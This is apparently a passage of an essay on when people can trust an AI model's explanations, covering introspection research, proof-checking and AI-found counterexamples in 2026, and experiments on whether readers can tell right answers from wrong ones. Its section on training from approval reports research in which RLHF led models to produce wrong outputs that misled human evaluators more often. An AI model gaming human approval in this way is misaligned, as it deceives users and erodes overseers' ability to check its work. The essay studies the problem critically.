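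In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often can't report what influenced them. In one experiment, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

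Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out a plausible reason from common beliefs about why people do things, without realising that they're guessing. In another experiment, people read a job applicant's file and said how much each fact about her had affected their opinion. Their reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who hadn't read the file, and mostly didn't match the facts' real effects. They were fairly accurate about how much each fact had affected their opinion of her intelligence, but so were the outsiders. This is much like Binder's test, except that people were no better than outsiders at explaining their own judgements.

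In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People detected at most 26% of the switches. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness. Claude's defence of the word "bread" is a similar mistake.

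These experiments deliberately hid the real influence or switched the choice, so they don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. People tend to do better when asked promptly about something they were attending to. Someone who added 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1 would probably tell you so. *Self-Interpretability* gives 0.80 as the highest correlation researchers have found between the weights people say they use and the weights they actually use. That is close to the 0.83 for a Qwen3 model, although the tasks differed and the model had been specially trained.

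Altman is right that we accept explanations from people who can't reliably observe their own minds, so it would be unfair to dismiss a model's explanation just because the model might have made it up. But people's explanations have other support that a model's may lack.

### Why we listen to people anyway

One reason to believe people's accounts of their own reasoning is that people are alike. If a friend tells you she carried the one, she probably did, because most people learned to add that way at school. Even if she is guessing about what went on in her head, she is drawing on what people generally do, which is likely to be true of her. Claude also drew on what people do when it wrote that it had carried the one, but it had used a different method, so the same statement is much better evidence about her than about Claude.

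Another is experience with the individual. You may know from years of friendship that your brother gives honest reasons for being late but invents them for forgetting birthdays. A user can learn something similar about a model, and models are easier to test than people. Researchers can put the same question to a model a thousand times and change one detail to see whether the stated reason mattered, which nobody can do with a person. They can also observe and replace some of the network's activity more precisely than anyone can with a living brain. But the woman in Knoxville doesn't yet have the benefit of most of these tests, and she can't tell from a model's good record of right answers whether its explanations are faithful.

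People are also answerable for the reasons they give. Brandom, whose account of assertion Sparrow and Flenady rely on, thinks giving a reason is primarily taking on commitments. If a friend says the haze must be smoke because the air monitors are reading high, he is committed to the readings being high and to whatever follows from that. He is entitled to the claim as long as he can defend it. If you show him the readings are normal, he has to find fault with them, find another reason or take the claim back. The assurance view of testimony also emphasises responsibility, but Brandom goes further and makes it part of what reasons are.

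This helps explain why an invented reason can be useful for predicting what someone will do, even if it is wrong about the past. Suppose a colleague says she turned down a job because of the long commute, when the real cause was a bad mood on the day of the interview. If she believes her own explanation, she may well turn down the next job with a long commute too. Johansson and Hall later found something like this in the laboratory, where people who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face afterwards.

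Muhammad (2026) tested Claude Sonnet against Brandom's standard in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. He took the model's short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments. He first moved the discussion into morally loaded terms to see whether the model's position held. Then he told it to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. By Brandom's standard, the model should have given up that premise and anything that depended on it, or explained why it didn't have to.

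The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly retract what it had said. Muhammad concludes that people can use models' explanations as tools when they reason together, but that models aren't yet clearly participants in that reasoning. One answer and two challenges are very little evidence, and many people would also have talked about changing their minds without fully doing so. A larger study could count how often models and people withdraw a claim when they should.

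Even a model that withdrew every refuted claim would do so only within one conversation. Unless the woman's app saves its past conversations and draws on them, a new chat starts without yesterday's reasons, and only she remembers them. By contrast, if your friend told you yesterday that smoke never reaches Knoxville on a south wind, and today he blames the haze on smoke though the wind is from the south, you can ask him to explain the contradiction, and so can anyone else who heard him.

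## If the reader can check the argument, does its origin matter?

Some reasons don't need anyone to vouch for them. Suppose a man asks a model whether 1,001 is prime, meaning a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The model answers that it isn't, because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. He checks by hand that 7 × 11 is 77, and that 13 × 77 is 770 + 231, which is 1,001.

He now knows that 1,001 isn't prime. He would still know it if he found out that the model had recalled the answer and added the factors afterwards, or had picked the three numbers at random. Learning that the model gets most questions about primes wrong would normally be a defeater, but his belief now rests on his own multiplication rather than on the model's answer. That should satisfy reliabilists, because careful multiplication is a reliable method, and internalists, because he can see every step.

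The philosopher Tyler Burge uses "justification" in a narrower sense that fits this case well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he holds that an inference justifies a belief if it is sound, its premises support the conclusion, and the believer understands why it leads from truth to truth. He contrasts this with "entitlement", which people can have without being able to explain it, as when they believe what they see. If the man had just taken the model's word, he would have had an entitlement at best.

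If the number had been prime, checking would have taken longer. Suppose he asks about 997 and the model says it is prime. There are no factors to multiply, so he has to try dividing 997 by each of the 11 primes up to 31. He can stop there because 37 × 37 is more than 997. Not every true claim comes with a short reason that anyone can check, however well the model explains it.

### Supporting a claim without tracing its cause

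On one view, a model's explanation should give reasons that support its answer, but need not describe the mechanism that produced the answer. People often treat each other's work this way. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess showed him formulas in dreams. Other mathematicians looked for proofs without settling where the formulas came from, and found that most were right and a few were wrong. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a general distinction between how someone discovers a result and how people justify it.

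Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, makes this idea precise for mathematics. A proof is "transferable" if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without relying on facts about how the author produced them. An expert who already accepts the premises and can see for herself that each step follows can learn from such a proof even if she doesn't trust its author. The author's intentions don't matter either. Unlike a friend's assurance, a proof that 1,001 isn't prime would work just as well if its author had meant it as a joke.

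This view suits a reader who has one claim to check, but it doesn't help her decide whether to rely on the model next time. After checking 1,001, the man still can't tell whether to believe the model when it says that 1,003 isn't prime and gives no factors. (The model would be right, because 17 × 59 = 1,003.) Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems, and not only in fields where they can verify the results.

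### Premises that someone has to supply

The woman in Knoxville can work out for herself that if the model's four steps are true, the haze is very probably Canadian smoke. She knows this conditional claim in much the way the man knows about 1,001. But to conclude that today's haze is smoke, she also has to believe the four steps. She can't check those by reasoning alone, so she has to take them from somebody.

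A citation lets her take premises from someone other than the model. Suppose the third step links to a satellite image on a weather agency's website. She has to open the link and check that the image shows this morning's sky and a band of smoke that reaches Tennessee. If it does, the model's reliability no longer matters for that premise, because she is now relying on the agency's testimony instead. The people at the agency probably know whether the premise is true, and they have to answer for mistakes. Even philosophers who think that a hearer can learn only what the speaker knows should accept that she can learn the premise this way.

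A cited page may exist and still not support the claim. A fire map might be a week old, or a wind report might be for the wrong city. Four links might lead to news sites that all copied the same press release, which gives the reader only one source. The reader also has to judge whether the publisher is in a position to know.

Mathematicians cite sources too, but Easwaran points out that if every cited paper contains a transferable proof, a mathematician could in principle follow the references and check everything herself. If the woman follows her own references to the end, she reaches an instrument reading that someone else took.

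Even if all four premises are true and well sourced, the model's selection of them may mislead her. It might have left out a report of thick fog at the airport and a brush fire in the next county. Learning one more fact can undermine the argument for Canadian smoke, whereas further truths never make the conclusion of a valid mathematical proof false. So with ordinary evidence, the origin of an argument can matter even after the reader has checked every step. She can protect herself by searching for evidence against the answer, or by asking the model for some and checking that too.

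Easwaran's main example has the same weakness, although it comes from pure mathematics. The Miller–Rabin test looks for numbers, called witnesses, that show a larger number isn't prime. A prime has no witnesses, but if a number isn't prime, at least three-quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. So if someone tries 20 smaller numbers at random, the chance of finding no witness for a number that isn't prime is less than one in a trillion (at most 1/4²⁰). Mathematicians still don't accept this as a proof. The philosopher Don Fallis objected that they accept long ordinary proofs that are more likely to contain a mistake. Easwaran answers that the test isn't transferable, because the reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random.

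That trust could be misplaced with 1,001, which is not prime. All but ten of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are witnesses against it, so an honest tester would almost certainly find one on the first try. A dishonest tester could report that 1,001 passed the test with 92, 456, 729 and 911. A reader could repeat all four calculations, find no mistake, and conclude that 1,001 is prime.

Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability can't explain why mathematicians reject such proofs completely. He has a point, since a suspicious reader can always pick her own 20 numbers and rerun the test. That gives her evidence that doesn't depend on the author's honesty, just as a search of her own would help the woman in Knoxville.

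### When a computer carries out the proof

Philosophers were arguing about whether people can learn mathematics from machines long before language models existed. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,834 cases, still too many for people to work through. They programmed a computer to check them, and it finished in 1976 after more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

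In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that knowledge of the four-colour theorem wasn't "a priori", meaning that it didn't come from reasoning alone. As *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* explains, he thought it depended on the premise that "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims", which people can establish only by experience. On this view, mathematicians know the theorem roughly as they know the temperature from a thermometer.

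Burge disagreed in 1998, comparing the computer with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof can rely on her memory of having established a step yesterday without first testing that memory. She infers the conclusion from yesterday's reasoning, and memory only keeps that reasoning available to her. Burge thought Appel and Haken could likewise rely on their program without first proving that computers are reliable, as long as they had no reason to suspect a fault. One might object that people do test computers, and that Appel and Haken would have been foolish not to. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* replies that the tests establish that the machine can do people's reasoning for them, but that the support for the theorem comes from the reasoning itself.

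*The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* (2008) also defends the view that such knowledge can be a priori. It rejects four arguments against this view: that nobody can survey the whole proof, that people need evidence that computers are reliable, that the machine or program might contain errors, and that using a computer turns mathematics into an experiment. Burge later gave up a related claim, that people can have purely a priori support for what they learn from another person's words. He came to think this was a large mistake, because they first have to perceive the words. The same problem seems to apply to anyone who reads a printout.

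Whether knowledge counts as a priori matters less to most readers than what they have to trust. Tymoczko agreed that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* argues that Appel and Haken understood their program, since at any moment they could in principle have said which case it was checking and how. Nobody can explain a language model's workings this way. If a model states a theorem without a proof, its track record may support believing it, but the hearer can't treat the model as doing her own reasoning faster. If the model writes out a proof, someone else can check the proof.

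### Two counterexamples from 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced two famous counterexamples that differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are rules that move points using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one rule sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*). The conjecture was that if a certain quantity, the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere for a polynomial rule, another polynomial rule can always undo it. To refute this, someone needs a rule that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place, since nothing can undo that.

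By July 2026, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. The arithmetic is harder than in the 1,001 case, but a reader can still check the result without knowing how the model came up with the rule. Anyone who knows some calculus can work out the determinant and put in the two points.

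The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős believed that this number could grow only barely faster than *n*. In May, OpenAI's model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The first explicit δ in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, although OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has raised it to 0.014. A checker has to follow the argument, which relies on algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers and fractions, because nobody can check the result by drawing the points and counting the pairs.

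Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI verified the proof first, according to Computational Complexity (2026). They then consulted Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who knew the methods. Litt is not involved with the company, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. He writes that it didn't take long to become convinced. He and eight other mathematicians published a shorter, human-verified version of the proof.

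They could do this without knowing how the model had found its argument. OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, and people had used another model to polish the proof before the nine discussed it. The model had built its number systems using powers of 3, and Alon and colleagues couldn't tell why. They found a line in the chain about possible "nuisances" with powers of 2, but used powers of 2 anyway and got a simpler proof. The chain did help them describe how someone might have thought of the idea, since in one line the model had reasoned that number fields deserved a closer look, but the proof would have been just as valid if the chain had been misleading.

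One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He would still have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation, presumably relying partly on colleagues who could follow it. Easwaran's standard allows for this. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of basic algebraic structures, is about 10,000 pages long, and no single person has been able to follow all of it. Readers have to take some of it on testimony, but experts can check any particular step themselves.

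People miss mistakes when they check proofs. Gonthier recalls in *Formal Proof* that Alfred Kempe published a solution to the four-colour problem in 1879 and that the Royal Society took ten years to realise it was wrong. Readers therefore have a reason to care where a long proof came from. Suppose a referee accepts every good proof she reads but also one bad proof in ten. If half of 1,000 proofs from one source are good, she accepts 500 good ones and 50 bad ones, so 91% of those she accepts are good. If only a tenth of the proofs from another source are good, she accepts 100 good ones and 90 bad ones, and the figure falls to 53%. It would fall further if the source were skilled at making bad proofs look good. The source matters little for 1,001, where one multiplication settles the question, but it matters for a hundred pages of number theory.

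### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that tests a proof in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, and however convincing it looks. Lean, one of the best known, requires the author to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. If the author leaves a gap, Lean marks the proof as incomplete. It can also list the axioms that a proof uses, so readers can see whether the proof relies on an extra assumption.

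People no longer have to read a proof of a million lines, but they do have to trust the kernel and the computer running it. Many people have examined and used the kernel, and people can run the same proof on another machine or with an independently written checker. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* concludes that someone can gain a priori knowledge of a theorem this way even if the proof is too long for any human to read and nobody understands the system that wrote it. That knowledge comes from the checker, which people do understand.

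A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose someone translates it into Lean and forgets the word "positive". A model could then disprove the statement in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but the disproof would not apply to Fermat's Last Theorem. The definitions need the same care, because a theorem about "primes" is about whatever the file defines as a prime.

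The theorem's statement needed particular care in the third case from 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of mathematics' million-dollar prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can, with the fluid reaching infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. People can accept the result without reconstructing what the agents did, but they do need to read the theorem. If the formal version had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, a proof could have produced infinite speeds trivially, by applying an infinite force.

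They also need to notice which theorem it is. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that the breakdown can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month in a post on the unforced results. "Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up" is a fair headline for both theorems, but they are different results.

The origin of the September proof matters for who gets credit, but not for whether the proof is valid. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

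Formal checking would help the woman in Knoxville very little, because she had no trouble following the reasoning. A program could confirm that her conclusion follows from her premises, perhaps with an added premise about how smoke travels, but it couldn't check what the sky looked like.

### Knowing that something is true and understanding why

Someone can check a proof and still not understand why its conclusion is true. Suppose a pupil wants to know whether 13 divides 246,246 exactly. She does the long division, gets 18,942 with no remainder, and knows that it does. Another pupil notices that 246,246 is 246 × 1,001, and that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. Both pupils have good justification for believing that 13 divides the number, but the second also sees why it does. He can tell at once that 7 and 11 divide it too, and that all three divide 385,385 or any other number made by writing a three-digit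 number twice.

The four-colour theorem has left many mathematicians in the position of the first pupil. *Proofs Versus Experiments* describes how some complained from the start that the proof lacked structure and elegance. Thomas, who helped to find a later proof, writes in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result is "not yet fully understood". A longer or more thoroughly checked list of cases would make people surer of the theorem without explaining why four colours are enough.

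Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, considers whether chatbots can give people understanding as well as knowledge. Malfatti assumes that understanding something depends on how well a person's beliefs fit together, as well as on knowing a correct explanation, which an accurate chatbot could provide. In one example, a pupil sees flamingos at Lake Constance and assumes they have escaped from a zoo. A good teacher works out what is puzzling him, tells him there is no zoo nearby, and connects the birds with things he already knows, such as the mild November weather and the parrots in the school courtyard.

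Malfatti told ChatGPT about the flamingos without asking a question. ChatGPT offered three possible explanations (migration, escape and deliberate release) and suggested whom to ask. Malfatti was impressed that it had responded to the unstated puzzle, and thinks that a perfectly accurate version would certainly let people gain knowledge. Whether it would also help them understand depends on how well it could fit its answers to what each person already believes. A few conversations can't establish how well ChatGPT does this, especially since Malfatti judged the replies and didn't test whether anyone understood more afterwards. But it is right to ask whether an explanation fits the person receiving it, because one that helps one person understand may be useless to another. This differs from checking a proof, since a proof checker accepts a valid proof even if no reader could make sense of it.

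The unit distance proof gave mathematicians some understanding, though perhaps less than they had hoped. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, gives a "moderated yes" when he asks whether it has taught people anything new about the problem. It shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Much of the understanding came from later human work, in which the nine simplified the argument, connected it with earlier results and discussed why people had missed it.

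STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, so the rule doesn't depend on where a proof came from. Someone who got a whole proof from a model would meet the requirement if she had studied it until she could explain it. Having a computer check every line of a proof would not replace the explanation.

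## What does an explanation add when the reader cannot check it?

Most people who ask a model a question can't study its explanation until they understand it well enough to give it themselves. The teenager stuck on algebra has to decide whether to believe steps he can't follow, and the woman in Knoxville may have no time to open a fire map. People have long had the same problem with human experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and has to decide which to believe without first becoming an expert.

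### What a novice can go on

The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thought that novices can often do better, and listed five kinds of evidence they might have:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. how many other experts agree
3. what qualified judges think of the experts, as shown by degrees and licences, for example
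4. signs of self-interest or bias
5. the experts' past records

A model's explanation mainly supplies the first kind, argument, which can help a novice in two ways. It helps directly if she becomes justified in believing the premises and sees that they support the conclusion, as the man did when he multiplied 7, 11 and 13. It helps indirectly if the way an expert argues is a sign that the expert knows the subject. Suppose a patient watches two doctors debate a treatment, and the first answers every point the second makes while the second answers none. The patient can't tell whether any of the answers are correct, but Goldman thinks she can reasonably conclude that the first doctor probably knows more.

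He gives much less weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert talks. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses sound well informed whether or not they are, especially where lawyers will pay for a convincing manner. The patient may also need some medical knowledge to use even the better sign, since she has to tell whether a remark answers the point or changes the subject.

The woman in Knoxville is in a worse position than the patient because nobody is arguing against the model's four steps, so she has to judge them mostly by how fluent they are. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that fluency is weak evidence of knowledge in a model because a model can produce it so easily, whereas a person who can talk fluently about satellite images and particle readings has usually spent years learning about them. Experiments would have to test this hypothesis.

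She has to look elsewhere for the other kinds of evidence. On self-interest, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Someone who asks a model which of two phones to buy might likewise want to know whether the model's maker sells one of them, and he can't learn that from a list of the recommended phone's good points.

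### What a convincing explanation is worth

Suppose the woman knows her app gets 80% of questions like hers right, and she finds its explanation convincing. How confident should she now be in the answer?

She needs two more numbers, which are how often right answers come with explanations that convince her and how often wrong answers do. Let *R* mean that the answer is right and *C* that she finds the explanation convincing. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

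P(*R* | *C*) = P(*R*) P(*C* | *R*) / [P(*R*) P(*C* | *R*) + P(not *R*) P(*C* | not *R*)].

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and a reader finds the explanations convincing for 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The reader is then convinced by 720 explanations for right answers and 120 for wrong ones. So 720 of the 840 answers with convincing explanations are right, or about 86%. The table shows how this percentage changes with the rate for wrong answers.

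| Wrong answers that come with a convincing explanation | Her confidence after a convincing explanation | Her confidence after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row she learns nothing from the explanation, however good it is, because she would have found it just as good if the answer had been wrong. (Iizuka's formula for filtering answers covers the special case in which a reader is exactly as good at accepting right answers as at rejecting wrong ones.)

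Explanations can be more useful as warnings than as reassurance. In the middle row, a convincing explanation raises her confidence by only 6 points, while an unconvincing one lowers it by 30. But the warning is less reliable when the model is rarely wrong. If the app is right 98% of the time and the other rates stay the same, an answer with an unconvincing explanation still has a 92% chance of being right. A reader who rejected all such answers would discard about 12 right ones for every wrong one.

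She can't find these rates by reading the explanation more carefully, since a convincing explanation feels the same whether the answer is right or wrong. She would have to record which explanations convinced her and later find out which answers were right. Without such a record, her own or someone else's, she doesn't know which row of the table applies to her.

### Why training on approval may weaken the sign

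Developers train models partly on which responses people prefer. People who can't check an answer will tend to prefer whichever response looks right, so this training rewards the model for explaining wrong answers convincingly as well as right ones. Suppose it raises the share of right answers with convincing explanations from 90% to 95%, and the share of wrong answers with them from 60% to 90%. A convincing explanation then raises the woman's confidence only from 80% to 81%.

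*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar result in an experiment. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this training.) After the training, people who evaluated the model's programs made mistakes 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%, and accepted more wrong outputs, although the model had not become any better at the task. When the researchers used a reward without the same flaws, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

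Those models are old, and developers now rely heavily on rewards for answers that a program can check. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, making a wrong answer persuasive does not raise it. But developers may still use people's preferences to train the explanation that a user reads, so its polish could reflect what people like even when the answer was trained for correctness.

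### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read 40 of a model's answers and estimated the probability that each was right. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to academic multiple-choice questions, and most of these people lacked expertise in the subjects. Others judged answers to trivia questions from a version of GPT-4o.

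The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the probabilities the models had computed for their answers scored 75% to 78%. So those probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and readers got little of it from the explanations.

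In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare phrases, a difference too small to mean much.

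Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both explanations and links to sources. They published their plan in advance and gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
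|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks strange because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more so with right ones, so people answered 47.7% of the questions correctly instead of 44.5%. With sources alone they answered 52.6% correctly, because sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

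Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because doubtful people were more likely to click. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always the case.

In this small set, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of its 12 explanations for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Goldman calls claims that only experts can assess "esoteric" and the rest "exoteric". The population figures may be esoteric for most readers, but the mismatch is exoteric, because anyone can see that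 the figures don't fit the answer. The contradictions made people more careful, but 70% still agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

### What people make of a model's reasoning

The explanations in those experiments were short and tidy. A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is longer and may include doubts and false starts that would help a reader.

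Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed five groups of 25 people answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The readers had finished secondary school, so they knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The last two columns of the table apply Bayes' rule to the results, assuming a model that is right 80% of the time.

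| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Chance it is right if a reader accepts it | Chance it is right if a reader rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 82% | 78% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 84% | 74% |
| The whole trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 85% | 68% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 84% | 71% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 85% | 71% |

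Readers who saw the whole trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as readers who saw arguments for and against the answer. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly, though with about 200 judgements in each group, that gap could be chance. Readers of the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. These figures don't support the sharp contrast in the paper's abstract, which calls traces "persuasive but not informative" and concludes that only arguments for and against the answer really helped readers judge it.

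Traces seemed to help people accept right answers, while arguments on both sides seemed to help them both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Arguments on both sides also give a novice something like Goldman's debate between experts, although here one model wrote both sides and may not have argued them equally hard.

Traces seemed most useful to readers who said they couldn't solve the problem. Their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among readers who said they knew how to solve it, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace, but these groups were small.

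Readers also said whether each trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published figures imply that the answer was right 55% of the time when they said yes and 44% when they said no, so their impressions were a weak sign of whether it was right. But they accepted 87% of the answers when they said yes and only 36% when they said no, a much larger gap than the 11-point difference in accuracy justifies.

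People can be good at finding mistakes in steps they can follow. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual questions. Fifty people looked for errors in the solutions, which were presented in six formats. With a plain step-by-step chain, they found the planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct chains. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they found 57.1% of the errors and reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions. Each person judged one solution in each format, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The questions were also much easier than an engineering entrance exam, and finding a wrong step is different from telling whether a final answer is right.

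Readers find a missing step harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 people each read one model's moral judgement of a situation shown in a picture and a short text. The researchers had sometimes removed an important step from the reasoning, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. People reported an error in 69.0% of the chains of reasoning with contradictions, 66.3% of those with invented details and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the chains that had no errors.

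Confident wording cut the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% but hardly changed how much people agreed with the verdict. Moral questions make this a hard test, because people who like a verdict may not look closely at the reasons for it. The result for missing steps is still worrying for the woman in Knoxville, because if the model leaves out a report of fog at the airport, its four steps contain no mistake for her to find.

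An error in the reasoning doesn't mean the answer is wrong, either. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that most errors in the traces it examined played no part in deriving the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. A reader who rejects an answer at the first wrong step will therefore reject many right answers.

A trace may contain useful signs of error that have little to do with how good its arguments look. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) examined puzzles that ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. On puzzles that had a solution, when a trace ended in a wrong answer, the model tended to start checking conditions earlier, repeat similar operations more often and finish sooner. A program that tracked these patterns could identify many of the wrong traces before the model gave its answer. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and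 colleagues (2026) describe a tool that checks each step's facts and logic and shows readers how an error spreads to later steps. They report that it helped people find faulty steps and trace the causes. Both tools need the trace itself, which the leading American companies mostly withhold.

### A record on questions like this one

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can judge some of that record, even if they couldn't judge the answers when the expert gave them, because some questions get easier with time. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if nobody else can follow the calculations.

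The woman in Knoxville can use this method by asking the app each morning whether the air monitors will show smoke at six in the evening, then checking them at six. If the app were wrong 10% of the time, it would have about a 4% chance of being right thirty days in a row (0.9³⁰). Thirty correct predictions in a row would therefore be good evidence that it is wrong less than 10% of the time.

The record would cover only questions of that kind. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, stress that models can do very well at one task and fail at a similar one without the user noticing the change. They draw on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must have knowledge and also some sign by which people who need information can tell that this is someone to ask. A score for each type of question would be such a sign, if readers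 can tell which type their question is.

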